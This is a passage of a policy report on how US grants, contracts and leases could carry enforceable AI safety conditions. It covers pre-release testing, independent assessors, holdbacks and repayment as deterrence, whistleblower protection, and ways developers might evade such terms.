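Biden signed the order six days before leaving office. Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14318, which offers federal land, faster permits and possible financial support to large data centres. The new order defines eligible projects mainly by investment size and electricity demand, and it does not require model evaluations.

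Other programmes give developers or researchers access to public computers:

| Programme | What recipients get | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, United States, from January 2024 | Free computing time, data and software for researchers and teachers | An approved project, the rules of whichever body supplies the computer, and reports on the work |
| Genesis Mission, United States, from November 2025 | Access to Energy Department computers, data and AI models for science | Vetting of users, cybersecurity standards, export controls, and agreements on ownership |
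| EuroHPC AI factories, European Union, from 2024 | Supercomputer time and support, often free for start-ups and small companies | An approved project, eligibility rules and limits on use |
| AI Research Resource, Britain | Time on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge | An approved project and the operators' rules on use and security |

The binding safety practices among these terms mostly concern security. The clearest example is the Genesis Mission, whose founding order requires the Energy Department to set strict rules for outside partners that use its data, models and computers. These rules can prevent theft and misuse of what the government provides, but they do not require a partner to check whether a model it has trained could be dangerous.

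The NAIRR pilot initially focused on research into safe and trustworthy AI, and Britain promised its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) priority access to the national computers. Both decisions direct public resources towards safety research, but they place no extra duty on teams that use the same computers for other work.

In Europe the stronger duties come from general law. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that place the most capable general-purpose models on the European market must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A start-up that sold such a model in Europe would have these duties whether it trained the model at an AI factory or in a private data centre in Texas. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, so a funding condition could add duties for those models.

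American AI grants carry the same general terms as other federal grants, such as the diversity certification and, where relevant, the rules on human subjects and dangerous pathogens. None of these terms covers the risks of an AI model itself.

The companies that train the largest models mostly own their computers or rent them privately, so a strict condition on the NAIRR pilot would mainly affect academics. The government has more influence over the large companies through federal land, power and permits, and Trump's order of July 2025 offers these without requiring any safety practice in return.

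### What Executive Order 14409 requires

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order about the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places most of its duties on the government. Agencies must strengthen their own systems' defences and set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with industry, to find and fix software weaknesses. They must also develop a classified method of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

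The order provides a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model qualifies and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The order's substantive terms mention public funding only once. The order gave OMB 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing AI that detects software vulnerabilities. Such grants could pay for useful safety work, but the provision does not require applicants to follow any safety practice to receive one.

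TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) suggests that companies with government contracts may feel obliged to take part in the voluntary review. That is plausible after the Anthropic dispute, because vendors have reason to fear the consequences of refusing the same administration. An unwritten expectation would be a poor substitute for a contract term, because a company could not tell exactly what it had to do and the government could not withhold payment from one that did too little.

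### Money for states that refrain from regulating

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use federal money to limit state regulation of AI. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill in May that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version made this a spending condition, under which states that accepted part of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure would have had to pause their AI rules.

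Supporters argued that companies could not follow 50 different sets of rules and that Congress needed time to write a national set. Opponents, including many state officials from both parties, replied that Congress had no national law ready, so residents would lose protection with nothing to replace it.

They also disputed how much money was at stake. Divided equally, $500 million is $10 million per state, which a large state could easily refuse. Critics feared the wording could also put at risk a state's share of the existing $42.45 billion broadband programme, an average of about $850 million. A threat to take back money already promised would have been easier to challenge in court. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not coerce states into expanding a health programme by threatening the funds for their existing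 one.

The Senate removed the plan from the bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to one. In December Trump revived part of the idea by executive order. He told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome, and told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. Under both schemes, a state could lose money for requiring a company to follow safety practices.

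### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

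The auditor may be the most useful part of the accord, since an outsider with access to a company's records could find problems that a government buyer would never see. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Under the accord, a company that ignores its auditor does not lose a contract, grant or lease. The False Claims Act would not help either, because signing the accord is not a claim for public money.

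## Designing safety conditions for publicly funded AI development

A legal research institute and two advocacy organisations have suggested ways to attach conditions to US public funding for AI. Their proposals covered different kinds of funding, and only two of the three addressed risks from the models themselves.

### The proposals

The legal analysis came from Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for Law & AI. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, they looked for ways to supervise the most capable, or frontier, models without new legislation. One option was to add a clause to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. Contractors would have to follow specified practices while developing a model, and could not release a sufficiently advanced one until government experts or outside auditors had judged it safe.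 The rulebook already contains similar clauses, such as one that requires refrigerator sellers to track and report ozone-depleting chemicals.

Bullock and colleagues thought a president could probably impose such a clause on contracts by executive order. They were less sure about grants, because the Constitution gives Congress the spending power. They wrote before the Ninth Circuit rejected the broad reading of the Procurement Act that such an order would depend on. They did not say who would enforce the clause, but presumably the agencies that award the contracts would.

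AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* asks Congress to attach conditions to every federal grant, loan, tax break and fast-track permit for data centres. The institute, which is critical of large technology companies, would rather end these subsidies and does not want conditions to justify new ones. The proposed conditions cover energy, water, pay and union rights. For example, recipients would have to pay at least a living wage and employ their data-centre staff directly, but they would not have to test their AI models.

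The institute's enforcement terms would suit a safety condition just as well. A company that broke the terms would automatically have to repay assistance in proportion to the breach. Officials would check compliance against independent data, such as the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance, not the company's own statements. Repeated breaches would end the assistance and bar the company from receiving more. A federal agency would receive monthly reports and have a duty to enforce the terms.

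The proposal closest to a safety condition on AI developers is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), which the advocacy group sent to President Trump on 11 May. To qualify for federal contracts, a developer would have to complete an evaluation and receive approval before releasing a model. The evaluation would cover cyberattacks and, at a minimum, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

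The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would develop the methods. It already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements (CNA, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*). It had signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the week before (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted Congress to create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

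Safety conditions on government purchases would let the government influence what developers do before a sale. They would not affect a developer that received a grant or leased public land but sold nothing to the government.

### A design in five parts

None of these proposals sets out a full safety condition for a development grant. A designer could borrow much of the missing detail from Americans for Responsible Innovation's later plan for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The table shows one possible design and separates published proposals from analysis based on the older wage and safety conditions.

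| Part | Term | Published proposal | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Named tests before a model's release or internal use, with a date for the next revision | Regular revision (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Writing the revision date into each award |
| Coverage | All models of a large developer and its affiliates; only the funded project at smaller recipients | Counting affiliates together (Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI Now Institute) | Different coverage by size |
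| Observation | An assessor assigned by the funder | Assigned assessors (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Paying for them from the grant |
| Sanction | Steps from a delayed payment to repayment and exclusion | Proportional repayment, then exclusion (AI Now Institute) | Holding back part of the grant |
| Complaint | Protection for people who report a breach | Protection for whistleblowers (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Pricing the tests separately, so that a whistleblower suit has a loss to measure |

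A testable term would specify the test, when to run it, which result triggers action and what the developer must then do. For example, before its staff use a new model for ordinary work, the developer might have to measure how often the model can break into a set of simulated company networks. If the model succeeded in more than 20% of attempts, the developer would have to tell the funder within three days and restrict access until an assessor approved its safeguards. The figures are invented, but an assessor could check each part of the term.

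These tests would go out of date much faster than a wage schedule. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a developer would release about seven models between annual revisions of the tests and about 22 during a three-year grant.

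Unlike a Davis-Bacon rate, a safety standard would have to change during the award, which raises the clear-notice problem from *Pennhurst*. The award could state how often the agency will revise the tests, within what limits and with how much warning. It could also let a developer that cannot accept a revision give up the rest of the grant without penalty.

A safety condition that covers only the funded project would let a company train its riskiest model elsewhere, as Biden's data-centre leases would have done. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a laboratory accepting federal money could be required to follow the specified practices whenever it develops a frontier model. But wider coverage makes accepting the money more burdensome. A university offered $300,000 of computing time would probably refuse it if the condition applied to every model on campus. Applying the condition to all models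 at large developers, but only to the funded project at other recipients, would reduce this problem.

### Who should check the tests

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what companies reveal when public buyers simply ask. They analysed 39 completed FactSheets, forms with 23 open questions that a coalition of American state and local governments gives to AI vendors. They also interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

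Vendors were fairly good at explaining what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 forms gave no performance results. Most of these 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a figure. Twenty-two forms received the lowest of three scores on training data. None of the evaluations that vendors reported used a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products.

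The vendors had reason to say little, because the forms could become public and competitors might learn from them. Some saw the form mainly as marketing. Others had built their product on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Kuehnert and colleagues advised the coalition not to base its quality certification solely on the forms.

This is good evidence against relying on voluntary answers, but weaker evidence about frontier developers. The vendors interviewed all worked for organisations of at most 200 people, and a grant could make answers compulsory and confidential. A developer would still want its model to look good, though. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite research that identified 43 questionable practices through which AI researchers can misrepresent a system's abilities without committing outright misconduct.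 A developer could therefore submit a misleading report without making up any numbers.

An outside assessor could repeat some of the tests and inspect the original records, but few organisations are ready to do this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government must do it first. Private assessors could join later under the group's plan. Developers would pay the fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would cap the share of an assessor's income that could come from any one developer. In the final phase, each developer would choose one assessor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. This would reduce the conflict of interest found in the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme.

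The government would need more money to do this well. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that CAISI's budget of $15 million is too small. Reserving 1% of a single $500 million grant for assessment would provide $5 million, equal to a third of that budget.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, also recommend paying for evaluation out of the project's budget. They want the contract, signed before anyone knows the results, to guarantee publication. Their organisation, Eticas, completed an audit in 2020 of a system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for welfare risks, but the report never came out. Another Eticas audit, of software used in Brazilian hospitals, had less alarming findings, and its funder published it. Eticas would gain from more demand for audits, but its experience is a good reason to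 settle publication early. A funder could still withhold details that would help someone misuse a model.

### Honest reports and protected complaints

Funders want developers to find any dangerous abilities in their models. If a developer loses its grant for finding one, its staff will have a reason to test less thoroughly next time. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that developers report how far AI is automating AI research, and that no developer be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. A funder could apply the same rule to every required test. The developer would then have to add safeguards after a bad result, but would lose money only if it skipped the test, hid the result or ignored it.

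Staff may be the only people who know that a colleague stopped a test early or left out its worst results. The group's plan would protect whistleblowers by law and let their reports trigger an inspection. But protection alone may not persuade someone to risk a career in a small industry, and a whistleblower suit under the False Claims Act pays well only if a court can measure the government's loss.

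Funders could make damages easier to calculate by listing the safety tests as a separate item in the grant's budget. If $20 million of the grant was for tests that the developer never ran, a court would triple that sum to reach damages of $60 million. An insider's usual share would be between $9 million and $15 million. The court would not have to decide how much less an untested model was worth, which would avoid much of the argument in *Circle C*.

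### Wage evasions and their AI counterparts

Most ways to evade a wage clause would have a close equivalent under a safety clause. The comparison in the table is this report's own analysis, although two of the proposals address evasion through affiliates.

| Wage evasion | Counterpart in AI development | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, such as recording a carpenter as a labourer | Labelling a model as below the threshold for testing | Computing bills, and an assessor's own tests of the model |
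| Subcontracting to a firm outside the wage clause | Moving the work to an affiliate | Accounts for the whole corporate group |
| False payrolls | Test reports that nobody has verified | Original test records, and a repeat of some tests |
| Stale wage schedules | Outdated tests | The date of the last revision, and top scores for every new model |
| Paying the full rate only while an inspector watches | Testing one version of a model and using another | A digital fingerprint of the tested version |

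Thresholds create an incentive to misclassify because a small change in the figures can remove the whole duty. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover only developers that had both begun training a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. A company could spend $2 billion and still be exempt if it kept every model just below 10^26 operations. The group acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect guide to a model's ability, since developers keep finding ways to achieve more with less of it, and would have the regulator review the computing threshold regularly.

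The group's letter in May used a test that is harder to avoid. It would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. A company could not escape by making one model slightly smaller or by dividing its spending between subsidiaries. The test would count affiliates together, so two subsidiaries that each spent $60 million would have a total of $120 million. AI Now Institute would similarly apply its limits to the parent company, including its joint ventures.

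Neither rule would cover an independent company that trained a model on the developer's behalf. To cover such a company, a grant would need a flow-down clause that binds anyone who trains, modifies or tests a model for the recipient and makes the recipient responsible for their breaches. The flow-down term in the GSA clause would be too narrow.

Like Davis-Bacon wage rates, safety tests can become outdated, so a developer can run every required test honestly and still miss a new danger. Assessors therefore need authority to report that a test no longer measures anything useful, and the funder needs a deadline for replacing it.

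It is easier to check whether the developer used the same version of the model that it tested. An assessor can calculate a short code from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. The developer would then have to show that the codes for the tested and used versions match, or explain why they differ. The code would not reveal changes to the software around the model, which can also affect what the model does, so the assessor would need a record of that software too.

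### Deterrence on a $500 million grant

Suppose a developer with a $500 million grant can save $20 million by skipping required tests, and has a 20% chance of being caught. The total sanction must reach $100 million ($20 million divided by 0.2) to remove the expected gain. If the funder holds back 10% of the grant until a final assessment, it can refuse to pay $50 million. The developer's expected loss is then $10 million, so it still gains $10 million on average by skipping the tests.

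| What the developer loses if caught | Total sanction | Expected cost at a 20% risk | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has to run the skipped tests | $20 million | $4 million | 100% |
| It loses the 10% holdback | $50 million | $10 million | 40% |
| It loses the holdback and has to run the tests | $70 million | $14 million | 29% |
| It loses the holdback and repays $50 million | $100 million | $20 million | 20% |
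| It loses the holdback and repays everything it received | $500 million | $100 million | 4% |

Making the developer run the tests late is like making an employer pay back wages, and deters cheating no better. Requiring the developer to repay another $50 million of the $450 million it has already received would bring the total to the necessary $100 million. Charging interest would stop a long dispute from reducing the value of that repayment. Discounted at 5% a year, $50 million repaid without interest after four years would be worth only about $41 million at the time of the breach.

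Full repayment would deter even a developer that expected a 95% chance of getting away with cheating. But the developer may already have spent the money, and officials may hesitate to ruin a project over $20 million of missing tests. A funder could reserve full repayment for deliberate concealment and use the holdback for lesser breaches.

Better detection can also close the gap. If an assessor raised the chance of detection from 20% to 40%, the $50 million holdback would be enough by itself. Spending $5 million on assessment might close the gap more cheaply than years of litigation over repayment, though nobody has measured how often assessors of AI developers would catch a skipped test.

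The $20 million may also understate the developer's gain from skipping the tests, since testing takes time as well as money. If skipping them brought the release forward by two weeks, and each week was worth $30 million in profit, the developer would gain $80 million in total and the necessary sanction would rise to $400 million. Starting the tests during training would shorten the delay and so reduce the gain from an earlier release.

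### Whether the government has enough leverage

These calculations assume that the developer wants the grant, but the largest companies may not need it. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that the company's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $65 billion. The agreement's annual value was therefore at most about 0.15% of that revenue. Even a $500 million grant paid in a single year would add less than 1%.

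A company has a financial reason to accept a condition only if the profit from the contract exceeds the cost of the condition. A contract that brings in $100 million a year at a 30% profit margin is worth $30 million a year. That might persuade a company to accept an assessment costing $10 million, but not to delay a model for two weeks if that would cost $250 million in profit. Ordinary contracts can therefore probably buy testing, records and access for assessors, but not long delays or a decision to abandon a profitable model.

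Public money gives governments more influence over smaller developers. A contract worth $100 million a year would be a fifth of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold in the May letter. Land, electricity and permits for data centres may matter more than cash to the largest companies, because they can't easily get these elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that large companies value government business more than its share of revenue implies. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that technology giants were proposing safety measures to keep receiving federal contracts. Other customers can trust a company more when it has a government contract and less when it loses one. Tomei and colleagues argue that the American military's purchasing standards shape whole industries, citing its annual budget of $916 billion. Most of that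 budget pays for things other than AI, so the total is weak evidence of the military's leverage over AI developers.

The government may also depend too much on a developer to exclude it. If replacing a supplier would cost an agency $150 million and cause a year's delay, the agency's threat to exclude it over $20 million of missing tests would be hard to believe. A holdback avoids this problem because the agency can withhold the money and keep using the system. Agencies could also make exclusion more credible by keeping a second supplier and the right to move their data, as the GSA clause now allows.

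### Developers that take no public money

Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could avoid their conditions by forgoing federal funding. To close part of this gap, they suggest forbidding contractors and grant recipients to do business with companies that break the conditions. A developer that refused public money would then risk losing many private customers. They call the proposal "novel and aggressive" but think it would probably survive in court. A Californian court has since blocked a similar ban on dealing with Anthropic. A general rule written in advance would be easier to defend, though it would bind companies that had never agreed to it.

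Biden's 2023 AI order included a milder condition for biology, under which recipients of federal research money would have to follow a framework for buying synthetic DNA. This gave suppliers a reason to screen their customers even if they received no grants, because federally funded researchers were important buyers. An equivalent AI rule could require grant recipients to use only models that had passed an independent assessment. It would work best where publicly funded researchers make up much of the market, but they are a small part of the market for the leading models.

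### Changes of government and political misuse

A safety condition could disappear after the next election, as several wage conditions did. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned Trump that the next administration could easily reverse an executive order and asked him to work with Congress on a statute. AI Now Institute argues that many conditions in the CHIPS programme were not binding and were dropped as officials carried it out. It contrasts them with a rule against certain research and licensing with "foreign entities of concern", which lets the Commerce Department recover up to the full amount of an award, though only if officials choose to enforce it.

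Congress may become more willing to act. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported in November that the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, hoped for more attention to consumer protection after Democrats take the majority in January. That does not guarantee that Congress will pass a bill the president will sign.

A condition that survives could still be misused. If a safety review decides who receives contracts, an official can use it to punish a company for criticism or reward a friendly one. The May letter proposes that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. This is a sensible protection against a biased reviewer, but it would do little to stop a president who wanted a particular result. Published methods, written reasons and a right of appeal would make misuse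 easier to challenge.

### Immature tests and the cost of compliance

A more technical objection is that nobody yet knows how to test reliably for some of these dangers. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous, and a test identifies 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag eight dangerous models and nine harmless ones, and miss two dangerous models. If every flagged model lost its funding, more than half the penalties would fall on harmless models.

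A more specific rule doesn't necessarily solve this. Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticise a New York City law that requires annual audits of hiring software against overall ratios. A system can meet those ratios and still treat a particular group badly at one stage of hiring. An AI developer could likewise pass a test of its model's average behaviour even if the model were dangerous in rare cases.

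A funder could treat a failed test as a reason for closer examination instead of an automatic penalty. It could also make payment depend on running the tests, keeping the records and applying agreed safeguards, and leave the final decision about danger to experts. These conditions would be easier to enforce fairly but, as with ethics boards, following the correct procedure would not guarantee safety. The May letter's stronger requirement, approval before release, makes more sense for risks the government can already measure well.

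Tomei and colleagues support purchasing standards but note that the cost of compliance can keep companies out and reduce competition. A $5 million assessment is 1% of a $500 million grant but half of a $10 million one. Funders could pay for assessments directly, or require the full version only for models above a threshold, though a threshold would give developers another reason to stay below it.

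Open models, which anyone can download and modify, need separate treatment. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the revised GSA clause, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, or control how they change it, so the assessment would have to come before release. It would be unreasonable to hold the developer responsible for every later version.

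### Comparison with direct regulation

Illinois regulates AI developers directly. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, S.B. 315, as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. A developer cannot avoid such a law by turning down a grant. The law also covers the companies with the most private money, which funding conditions influence least.

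An annual audit would lag behind new models just as annually revised tests would, but what the standard requires matters more. After Illinois passed its law, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. If developers largely write their own plans, an auditor may confirm that a company followed its plan without establishing that the plan is adequate. A funding agency could demand more of its recipients without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

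The group's proposed federal law would go much further than Illinois's. The government would set minimum standards, revise them on a fixed cycle and send examiners into each large developer, as the Federal Reserve does with the biggest banks. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. A funder, by contrast, could stop paying for a dangerous model but could not order a company to shut down a model the company had financed itself.

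On 16 September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for government standards and mandatory independent audits. Third Way also wants a law, which would forbid the release of a powerful model that failed its review. Both argue that voluntary arrangements are too weak because companies can limit or abandon them. That criticism applies less to a grant, which binds the company once it accepts the money, although the company can still refuse the next grant.

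Passing a law does not ensure compliance either. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, fewer than 5% of the employers covered by New York City's hiring law published an audit. They report that compliance with rules on public access to funded research rose above 80% once funders linked enforcement to grant payments. These figures are not a fair comparison of laws and funding conditions, because publishing a paper is much easier than auditing software, and researchers depend on grants in a way that most employers do not. But they do suggest that withholding money can be effective when the recipient needs it and the funder can easily check compliance.

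A government could combine a general safety law with conditions on public money, as the United States does for wages with the general minimum wage and the Davis-Bacon Act. The law could set minimum requirements for every large developer, while grants and leases could require more frequent tests or wider access for assessors. Developers would then have less reason to refuse public money, because refusing would exempt them only from the additional requirements.
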